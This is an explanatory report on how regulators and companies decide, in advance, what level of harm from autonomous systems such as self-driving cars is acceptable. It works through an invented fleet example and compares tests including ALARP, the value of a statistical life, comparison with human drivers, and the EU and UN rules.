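# Accepting residual harm in advance when setting rules for autonomous systems

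## What does it mean to accept harm before it happens?

Accepting harm in advance means deciding, before any particular injury occurs, to permit a system despite a known or estimated risk that it will hurt someone. Governments have long made such decisions about medicines, factories and roads. Governments and the companies that build autonomous systems now make them about those systems, which are machines that choose their own actions. Self-driving vehicles are the main case, because their rules, accident data and liability laws are the most developed.

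### Autonomous systems, rule-setting bodies and residual risk

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions independently of human control. It treats autonomy as a spectrum, from software that advises a doctor, who then decides, to a car that both selects a manoeuvre and carries it out. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a driverless underground train is only automated because it cannot deviate from fixed rules, while an autonomous robot works out for itself how to reach a goal and usually learns as it goes. Self-driving cars are nevertheless usually called "automated vehicles", meaning vehicles that can perform the whole driving task themselves, at least in some conditions, without a human monitoring them.

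A rule-setting body is whoever decides what such a system may do, whether a legislature, a minister, a regulator, a standards committee or a company. Companies are included because official rules leave many decisions to them. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), sets a minimum level of performance and lets each maker choose its own margin above that, on the ground that makers differ in how much risk they accept.

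Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after designers and operators have taken the available safety measures, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. Van Lier and colleagues compare it to the risk on a playground. The builder can keep the climbing frames low, soften the ground and remove sharp edges, but some child will still fall. They add that a risk does not become acceptable merely because nobody can remove it.

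### Why every permission leaves some failures in place

No designer can list everything a self-driving car will meet in a city, and the city keeps changing after the car is on the road. With no driver to take over, the car must also act when no option is fully safe. Its software is hard to predict too. Burton and colleagues give the example of a component that classifies camera images. It may rate a patch of one video frame as 83% likely to contain a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it may rate the same object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign.

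A car with readings like these needs a threshold, a level of probability at which it brakes. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) shows what goes into choosing one. Let p be the probability of a collision, let M be the cost of missing a real collision, and let F be the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs M × p on average. Sounding the alarm costs F × (1 − p). The alarm is the cheaper choice whenever

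p > F / (F + M).

In the paper's example, a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for sounding the alarm is a collision probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The same calculation applies to automatic braking.

The best threshold under this formula still produces both errors. With the threshold at 9%, a car brakes in situations with a 10% chance of collision, and nine times out of ten it brakes unnecessarily. It drives on in situations with an 8% chance, and eight times in a hundred it hits something. Better sensors would make these intermediate readings rarer, but as long as any remain, someone has to set M and F by judging how bad different harms are, which sensors can't measure.

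### An invented fleet

The following example is invented. A fleet of 10,000 automated cars drives 500 million miles a year, or 50,000 miles for each car. Its operator can set the cars to brake readily, on weak evidence of a person ahead, or less readily, on strong evidence only. Ready braking spares pedestrians, but false alarms make cars stop short and other drivers run into them from behind. The yearly deaths, as long-run averages, are these:

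| Setting | Pedestrians | People in following cars | All deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes readily | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Brakes less readily | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Neither row contains a zero, and going to extremes does not produce one. A fleet that never brakes on suspicion has no false alarms, but it hits pedestrians it would otherwise have stopped for. A fleet that brakes at every faint sensor signal keeps halting in front of traffic. The operator could park all 10,000 cars, but people would then make the same journeys in other vehicles, which also cause deaths.

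The choice of setting also affects who dies. Switching from less ready to ready braking saves two pedestrians a year but kills one more person in a following car. That person would have lived under the other setting and may never have dealt with the fleet. A body that counts every death equally will choose ready braking, because it leads to three deaths a year instead of four. On these numbers, a body would prefer less ready braking only if it counted a death in a following car as more than twice as bad as a pedestrian's. Someone could hold that view without disputing the numbers, perhaps because a false alarm is wholly the car's doing, whereas a pedestrian may have stepped out without looking.

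### The same choice in real braking systems

Engineers face this trade-off when they tune emergency brakes. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes how makers at the time kept false alarms extremely rare, because a sudden stop is itself dangerous, and accepted more missed collisions as a result. Two recent designs show opposite patterns of error. In simulated driving, an initial setting in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) triggered the brakes at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. For traffic crossing a car's path, the system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) braked needlessly in only 1.12% of harmless trials but missed 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. The tests differ too much to rank the two systems. The high miss rate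 is also partly deliberate, because the second system is a last-resort backup to a main system that should deal with most crossings earlier.

The way an organization measures harm can bias the choice before anyone discusses it. The GatedVLA team built its brake for a contest that penalizes front and side impacts but not being hit from behind, so the scoring rewards ready braking. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* acknowledges this and warns that causing rear-end collisions on a real road would be a severe hazard. In the invented fleet, such a scoring rule would not count two of the three deaths under ready braking.

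False or excessive braking by automated cars has already injured people, including people outside cars. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by Zoox's automated cars contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a car's protection, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and three caused injuries. The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) describes two situations in which the cars might brake hard unexpectedly: a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, and a motorcyclist coming up fast from behind. For another company, Cruise, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events, a count that includes justified stops. Cruise cars contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Nobody died in either set of crashes, so they do not confirm the death figures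 in the invented example.

Both companies changed their software and gave NHTSA data showing improvement, so the trade-off can be eased. *Vision Zero* proposes easing it another way, by limiting how abruptly the car slows. A false alarm then does less damage, so the maker can set the system to miss fewer real dangers. A rule-setting body can press for such improvements, but it has to choose among the systems that exist when it decides.

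Strict tests do not remove the choice to accept some harm either. When NHTSA wrote its emergency-braking rule, several suppliers and a carmakers' association asked it to pass any car that succeeded in five of seven test runs. NHTSA refused because this would allow some failures under ideal conditions, and said that striking a person is "not acceptable at any speed under any conditions". Yet it estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. In 2019, crashes in the United States killed 6,272 pedestrians, and rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people. A rule can therefore allow no failures on the test track and still leave many deaths on the road. NHTSA also conceded that its two tests for false braking could not rule it out.

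Delaying a safety rule also harms people. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, announced a proposal to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 and asked for data on false alarms. The agency argued that the technology had progressed less than it expected. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and a further danger to everyone on the road. Each side points to real people whom the other's timetable would put at risk.

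### A rate of harm, a particular injury, and the failures nobody foresaw

A body that permits the invented fleet on its ready setting accepts 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers write such a decision as an inequality. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) cites one from ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, in which a system is acceptable if E[H] < A with a stated level of confidence. E[H] is the expected harm per mile or per hour, and A is the highest level the body will tolerate. The formula doesn't identify the three victims, and nobody knows who they will be when the body decides. If the body knew which car would kill whom and when, it could keep that car off the road.

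Accepting the rate is thus different from accepting her death, and this remains true after the crash. Suppose that three people died that year, as forecast, and that she was one of them because a mechanic ignored a broken sensor. The mechanic's conduct is no better because the total is within the accepted rate. A single year's total is also weak evidence of the rate, since if deaths occur independently at an average of three a year, about one year in twenty will have none.

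The deaths in the example come from kinds of failure that engineers foresee, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, and a body can put an estimate on each. Nobody thinks of some other failures until they happen. Van Lier and colleagues separate uncertainties, which evidence can help to measure, from unknowns, for which there is no evidence yet. In their playground example, falls are foreseeable, but rising temperatures have since made some equipment hot enough to burn children. Many cases lie in between. Cruise described a car that was turning left across traffic when an oncoming vehicle approached at about 40 miles an hour in a right-turn lane with a limit of 25. The car predicted that the vehicle would turn into its path and braked, but the vehicle went straight and struck it. Designers of such cars know that left turns are dangerous, but they could easily leave that particular sequence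 out of a test plan.

A body can accept a foreseen failure at a stated number, but it can accept only exposure to an unforeseen one, since it has not described what might happen. It can protect against unforeseen failures by limiting how many people such a failure could affect and by keeping the power to reverse its decision. For this reason, van Lier and colleagues require that the assessment stay open to revision as a condition of acceptability.

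### Permission, blame and payment

Suppose the fleet runs on its ready setting and a false alarm kills the driver of the car behind. People often confuse three decisions related to that death. The first is whether to permit the fleet, which the rule-setting body decided before the crash by considering all 500 million miles. The second is whom to blame for their conduct, which depends on what that person knew and could control. There may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The third is whom to make pay for a loss that has already happened, and that the driver's family will bear if no one else does.

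Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Burton and colleagues note that under English law, a regulator's approval of a product does not protect anyone from claims by people the product injures. They also note that an employer must pay for an employee's careless driving on the job even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company can also file a recall without admitting a fault. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), Cruise maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers and disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, but it filed the recall to close the investigation. Confusing these questions does the most damage when someone concludes from a death alone that the permission was a mistake. By that reasoning, both settings of the invented fleet are mistakes, and so is every other way of making the journeys.

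An injured person can seek compensation on any of three legal grounds. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the carelessness, and under this rule a maker who took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its product caused the harm.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The injured person usually still has to prove something about the product, such as a defect that caused the injury.

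A no-fault scheme pays injured people through a fund or an insurer without deciding who was at fault. The injured person only has to show that the scheme covers that kind of injury.

The legal route matters a great deal to the dead driver's family. In a negligence claim, they would have to show that the engineers were careless in setting the car to brake so readily, and the company could answer that this setting kills the fewest people. Under strict liability, they could argue that a car that stops when nothing is there is defective, however carefully it was designed. Under a no-fault scheme, neither carelessness nor a defect would be at issue.

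The rest of this report starts with permission, because a system must be allowed to operate before it can cause an accident. It covers how a body can test whether a level of harm is acceptable, what levels regulators of self-driving vehicles have accepted, whether it is fair to expose some people to risk so that fewer suffer overall, who may accept a risk for others, and how anyone can check that harm stays within the accepted level. The report then discusses blame, first in theory and then as the public and the criminal courts assign it, followed by payment under liability law and under no-fault schemes. The last two parts consider general-purpose AI, to test whether the approach works outside traffic, and how much of the approach the evidence supports.

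## By what tests can a level of harm be called acceptable?

Somebody must choose the limit A before an engineer can check whether expected harm stays below it. Safety regulators choose it in different ways. Some require more precautions until the next one would cost far too much for the good it does. Others put a money value on avoided deaths, compare a new system with whatever it replaces, or set a maximum probability of harm. These tests can give different results for the same system, as they do for the invented fleet.

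### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined the idea in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. The owner of a workplace weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* stresses that this differs from balancing costs against benefits, because the owner must take the precaution by default. In its two deliberately easy examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

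UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view for pipeline operators, puts the rule as a formula. An owner may omit a measure only if

cost / benefit > D,

where D, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1. HSE has no formula for D itself and says that inspectors must judge each case. Its nuclear inspectors do have rules of thumb. They start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for the public they use 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The more danger people are in to begin with, the more the owner must spend to remove a given amount of it.

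Most owners never do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognized good practice and does not let them use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine it. A new technology may have no good practice to follow, so the calculation matters more for autonomous systems than for familiar equipment such as ladders.

ALARP operates between two limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. Above it, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the case is exceptional. The lower limit is 1 in a million a year for both groups. Below it, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for further action, although the owner must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

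HSE developed these limits for nuclear power stations in 1988 and has said that other industries need not have exactly the same ones. It still relies on the framework but concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the invented fleet, on its ready setting, serves a city of one million people. Three deaths a year is an average risk of 3 in a million for each resident, which is near the bottom of HSE's tolerable range. Now suppose that half the expected deaths fall on 10,000 people who live and walk along the busiest routes. Their risk is 1.5 in 10,000 a year, which is above HSE's limit for the public. HSE wrote its limits for work activities, not city traffic, but the example shows how a low average can hide a high individual risk. To avoid this, HSE assesses the risk to hypothetical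 people, including the person with the most exposure.

An ALARP assessment leaves out some harm that a safety measure may cause elsewhere. In HSE's example, a railway raises its fares, and some passengers may switch to driving, which is more dangerous. The railway need not count this harm because it does not control how people travel, though HSE adds that the government may properly consider it. Similarly, an expensive precaution could raise the price of a ride in an automated car and send passengers back to cars with worse drivers. The operator could then satisfy ALARP while total deaths rose, and only a body that looked beyond the operator's own service would notice.

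### Putting a money value on avoided deaths

To compare a precaution's cost with its benefit, regulators have to express the benefit in money. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. HSE's figure in 2001 was £1 million, which meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid that, they would spend £1 million and prevent one death among them on average. The figure is not what a court would award for a particular death.

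The risk of death already plays a part in people's choices of jobs and consumer products, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes. Economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is updated as prices and incomes change, currently puts that value at $14.2 million. This figure took effect in March 2026 and applies to analyses with 2025 as their base year. At that value, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of death is worth $142 to an average person.

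An ordinary cost-benefit test approves a precaution if

deaths avoided × value of a statistical life > cost,

with any other benefits added on the left. Suppose the fleet's operator can fit a sensor that costs $400 per car per year and prevents one death every two years. For 10,000 cars the sensor costs $4 million a year. It prevents half a death a year, so each death avoided costs $8 million. That is well below $14.2 million, and the sensor passes. ALARP requires it too, since its cost does not even exceed its benefit.

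The two tests give different results when the sensor costs more. The table uses the US value and, for ALARP, a disproportion factor of 3. It combines American and British practice only for illustration.

| Sensor cost per car per year | Cost per death avoided | Cost / benefit | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP with D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $8 million | 0.56 | Fit it | Fit it |
| $1,000 | $20 million | 1.41 | Leave it out | Fit it |
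| $2,500 | $50 million | 3.52 | Leave it out | Leave it out |

The operator stops paying at $710 per car under the ordinary test and at $2,130 under ALARP. If D were 10, the factor HSE's nuclear inspectors use for high risks to the public, even the $2,500 sensor would be compulsory. An operator and a regulator could agree on every fact about the sensor and still disagree about D.

They might also disagree about the facts. The $400 sensor passes the ordinary test only if it prevents at least one death about every three and a half years. If it prevents one every four years, each death avoided costs $16 million and the sensor fails. A few years of crash records would not be enough to distinguish these two rates. HSE therefore advises owners to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when using the analysis to argue against a precaution.

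The value of a statistical life is partly a policy choice. The US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) records that the department started with a value of $2.5 million in 1993. At that value, unadjusted for inflation, the $400 sensor would fail. In 2001 HSE used twice its usual value for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, then reversed that decision in February 2026.

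The result also depends on timing, because economists discount future benefits on the ground that people prefer good things sooner. HSE's guidance leads to an effective rate of 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits. At that rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts for about 74% as much as preventing one today. At the 3.5% rate HSE uses for costs, it would count for 50%. For distant, irreversible harm, the choice of rate can decide whether the harm is acceptable before anyone has examined it.

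Apart from moral objections to adding up lives, HSE points out that a pure cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk. If every precaution for the people on the busiest routes cost more than $14.2 million per death avoided, leaving them at a risk of 1.5 in 10,000, or 1 in 100, would pass the test. HSE sets an upper limit to prevent this.

### Comparison with what already exists

A regulator can avoid pricing lives by requiring only that a new system pose no more risk overall than the old one. Railway engineers call this rule GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall").

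European railway law relies on similar comparisons. The European Commission (2013) lists principles for judging whether a significant change to a railway is acceptable, the first of which is compliance with codes of practice. No such code exists yet for an automatic system that spots obstacles and brakes a train. According to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), developers must therefore either compare the system with an existing reference system or estimate the risk directly and check it against numerical targets. The European Commission (2020) also bases the maximum risk allowed for each national railway on that railway's current safety record.

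Past accident rates can be used to set limits on future harm. *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design* (Sykora, Holicky and colleagues, 2018) reports targets that an earlier study derived from accidents on the Italian, Austrian and German railways. That study assumed that the safety of the previous two or three decades was acceptable. For accidents that kill 1 to 10 people, the target is one per billion train-kilometers. A 50-kilometer tunnel with 200 trains a day carries 50 × 200 × 365 = 3.65 million train-kilometers a year, so the target allows about one such accident every 300 years. The tunnel's limits for deadlier accidents are about one every 3,000 years for those that kill 11 to 100 people and one every 30,000 years for those that kill 101 to 1,000.

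The whole argument depends on the study's assumption that the existing railways were safe enough. If they killed more people than they should have, the risk allowed for the new tunnel is also too high. GAMAB also does not require any improvement on the old level of safety, however cheap.

Another railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from human death rates instead of the old technology. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists it with GAMAB among the criteria that other industries use. The rule takes the age group with the lowest background death rate and lets a new system add only a small fraction to it:

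added risk per person ≤ f × m,

where m is that lowest rate and f is the permitted fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 200 deaths per million people a year and f is 5%. A new system may then add 10 deaths per million. The fleet adds 3 per million across the city, so it passes on average, but it adds 150 per million for the people on the busiest routes and fails there. Because the limit applies to each person, it can protect a minority whom GAMAB would overlook. It considers systems one at a time, however. Twenty systems that each added the full 5% would together double the lowest death rate.

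Autonomous systems are usually compared with the humans they replace. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a positive risk balance as a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. To estimate the automated car's risk, an assessor divides driving into scenarios, such as a cyclist crossing ahead. The assessor multiplies each scenario's frequency by the probability and severity of a crash in it, then adds up the results.

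Suppose human drivers would kill five people over the fleet's 500 million miles. The fleet kills three on its ready setting and four on its less ready one, so both settings pass, with or without the $400 sensor. The operator therefore cannot use the comparison with humans to choose a setting or decide whether to buy the sensor. The result also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. If sober, attentive people in modern cars would kill only two, the fleet fails on both settings.

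The balance can also be positive when deaths shift from one group to another. For example, the five deaths under human driving might be one pedestrian and four people in cars, while the fleet on its less ready setting kills three pedestrians and one person in a following car. Total deaths would then fall from five to four, but pedestrian deaths would triple. The UN and EU vehicle rules also use human driving as their baseline, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how they could deal in practice with anything beyond net accident figures.

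### A fixed probability

Aviation regulators set some limits without reference to cost or to an earlier system. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements that borrows from other industries, puts the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, or one in a billion. US nuclear guidelines are on the order of 10⁻⁴ a year for damage to a reactor's core and 10⁻⁵ a year for a large early release of radiation. Such targets can also cover less serious events. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations.

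If the fleet averages 25 miles an hour, it drives for 20 million hours a year, and three deaths amount to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would be 150 times stricter, equivalent to one death every 50 years for this fleet. The comparison is rough, because a catastrophic condition in an airliner can kill hundreds of people, but it shows that a fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fall far short of an aviation target.

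Nobody can confirm such a small number by waiting. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below λ, an operator with no failures at all needs

−ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

hours of operation. For 10⁻⁹ that is three billion hours, which would take the fleet 150 years. Aviation engineers therefore rely on models and on qualitative evidence about how the aircraft was built. One common step in such models is to multiply the rate of a triggering event by the chance that the safeguards fail. If a fault occurs once in ten years and the target is one harmful outcome in 10,000 years, the safeguards may fail at most once in a thousand faults.

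The result depends on whether the engineers thought of the right faults. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared predicted losses at nuclear plants with a database of 99 events that each cost more than $50,000, and found that the predictions were significantly too low. In the database, the chance of a loss larger than x fell roughly as x⁻⁰·⁷, so the chance of exceeding a loss ten times as large was about a fifth as high. If that pattern continued without limit, the expected loss would be infinite, and no system could satisfy E[H] < A. Losses presumably have some upper limit, but the average would depend almost entirely on that limit, and there is least evidence about the largest accidents.

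Regulators who worry about very large accidents sometimes set a separate limit for them. Sykora and colleagues give the general form as

F ≤ a × N⁻ᵏ,

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, and a and k are constants. With k = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With k = 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. HSE sets a single point of this kind for industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived the figure from the risk around chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Behind the number, then, is a political decision about one place.

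A limit on deaths per accident also works poorly for automated fleets. One faulty software update could cause 50 separate crashes in a morning, each with one death. These would count as 50 small accidents unless the regulator treated them as a single event.

### Limited, justified and open to revision

Without the $400 sensor, the invented fleet is safer than the human drivers it replaces, but it breaches ALARP and misses an aviation target by a factor of 150. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria take such different forms that engineers find it hard to compare a system's residual risk with them. HSE combines tests by setting a fixed limit on individual risk, comparing cost and benefit below that limit, and applying good practice throughout. Someone still has to choose the numbers, however. *Is it safe enough?* (Van Veen, 2014) makes this criticism of the colored charts that railways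 use to sort risks into acceptable and unacceptable, since the people who draw up a chart also decide its boundaries.

Van Lier and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable but does not fully settle how they should judge it. They propose that residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

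A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. Whether it is limited depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, how many people are at risk and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, and whether many small risks could add up to a large one. On this view, a frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but a catastrophic or irreversible harm is not acceptable just because it is unlikely.

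Whether a level of harm is justified depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues stress that public acceptance is not enough, because people may put up with a technology when they lack information or have no realistic alternative. They rely on openness to revision to guard against unforeseen failures.

HSE's framework already contains much of this. It expects risks in its tolerable range to be kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. Van Lier and colleagues mainly add attention to power and redress, which none of the numerical tests measures.

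Under Van Lier and colleagues' conditions, a permit for the invented fleet would fail if it had no review procedure or if the body had never asked who was likely to be hit. But the conditions do not settle whether the operator must buy the $1,000 sensor, because they require risks to be reduced "as far as reasonably possible" and include no equivalent of D. The warning about irreversible harm does not settle it either. A strict reading would forbid both the fleet and human-driven cars, since every death is irreversible, while a looser one would leave the body to decide how much weight irreversibility deserves.

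The conditions also don't determine which of the two braking settings is acceptable, since the body could give a public reason for either one and keep the decision open to revision. They do specify which questions the body must answer in public, and they rule out permissions granted without addressing those questions. Van Lier and colleagues would have a group of experts and other stakeholders decide, for each context in which a system is to operate, whether to accept the risk, reject it, or send the system back for further risk reduction. They leave open who should oversee that process.

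## What level of harm have regulators of self-driving vehicles accepted?

Most regulators of self-driving vehicles judge the vehicle against a human driver, but they differ over which driver to use. Of Germany, the European Union, the United Nations, Great Britain and the United States, only the European Union has published an acceptable number of deaths.

### Germany's ethics commission

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving. It said automated vehicles should be licensed only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. If vehicles met this condition, it said, technically unavoidable residual risks were no reason to keep them off the road. The commission set no numerical threshold. The invented fleet meets the condition on both of its settings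 because it kills fewer than the five people human drivers would kill.

Another of the commission's rules, on unavoidable accidents, forbids any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not swerve into one bystander to spare two other people. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

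The fleet's braking setting looks like general programming, since the operator chooses it long before any emergency and does not know whom it will affect. A stricter reader could object that ready braking saves two pedestrians but causes one more death in a following car, so choosing it also means weighing victims against each other. The commission did not define the distinction precisely enough to settle that dispute.

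### The EU's figure of one death in ten million hours

The commission's rules were advisory, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes similar protections binding in EU law. It covers fully automated vehicles that drive in a set area or on a set route, or that park themselves. When a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside.

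The regulation requires vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall danger to occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

A footnote to that duty suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, could serve as an indicative criterion for bringing these systems to market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

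The EU figure would allow two deaths over the invented fleet's 20 million hours of driving a year. The fleet exceeds that on both settings, but it still meets the definition of reasonable risk if human drivers in a comparable service would kill five people. The operator could therefore exceed the EU figure and still argue for approval.

The choice of unit also matters, because a limit on deaths per hour allows slower vehicles to cause more deaths per mile. At the fleet's average of 25 miles an hour, one death in ten million hours equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. For a shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour, it equals 1 death per 100 million miles, or two and a half times as many.

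In the regulation's driving scenarios, the Commission also accepted, though less visibly, that vehicles will hit some pedestrians. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view. If something such as a parked van hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle need only slow by 20 km/h before impact. A car traveling at 50 km/h may then hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h, with 36% of its original kinetic energy.

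For a vehicle that cuts into the lane ahead, the regulation's values follow a formula. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if

TTC ≥ v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where TTC is the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. β is the braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The regulation assumes that β is 6 m/s² for most vehicles. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, they must avoid the collision if they have at least 1.41 seconds.

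If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the assumed deceleration falls to 2.4 m/s² and the threshold rises to 3.05 seconds. When another car cuts in with two seconds to spare, a robotaxi with belted passengers must avoid it, but a shuttle with standing passengers need not. Hard braking could throw those passengers to the floor. But when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the assumed deceleration is 6 m/s² even if passengers are standing. The regulation thus exposes standing passengers to harder braking to protect a pedestrian than to avoid a car, presumably because the pedestrian has no protection.

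The EU also limits how many people an unforeseen failure can affect. Under its small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. If each drove as much as a car in the invented fleet, the first 1,500 would drive for 3 million hours a year, and the indicative figure would allow about one death every three years.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. The Commission requires them to avoid all such collisions because a slow car in a parking facility can usually stop. It left the fatality figure for other uses unchanged.

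### The UN's careful and competent driver

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two versions of international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, and it binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into domestic law.

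Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives member countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

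Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes the draft's central requirement that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Matching such a driver is a higher standard than matching the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers would kill only two people over the invented fleet's mileage, the fleet fails the UN's comparison.

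A manufacturer shows that it meets the requirement through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must show that it has set safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended use. It must also show that any residual risk is below the threshold of unreasonable risk.

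For the invented fleet, the overall claim might be that the cars are safe enough for one city. One supporting claim would be that false alarms rarely cause rear-end crashes. The operator would back this second claim with simulations, track tests and road data, and explain why those tests represent the city's traffic. The authority could then inspect the evidence, ask for more tests and follow the cars' record after launch.

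This approach replaces much of what a conventional vehicle test does. At a meeting in March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The minutes appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The choice is sensible because a fixed set of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a manufacturer can tune a car to pass the tests.

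The drawback is that the accepted level of harm can vary with the manufacturer's argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed clarification to the guidance that accompanies the rules. Manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is. They could use data on a reference group of drivers, a description of good driving behavior, or both, and no approach would be presumed better than another.

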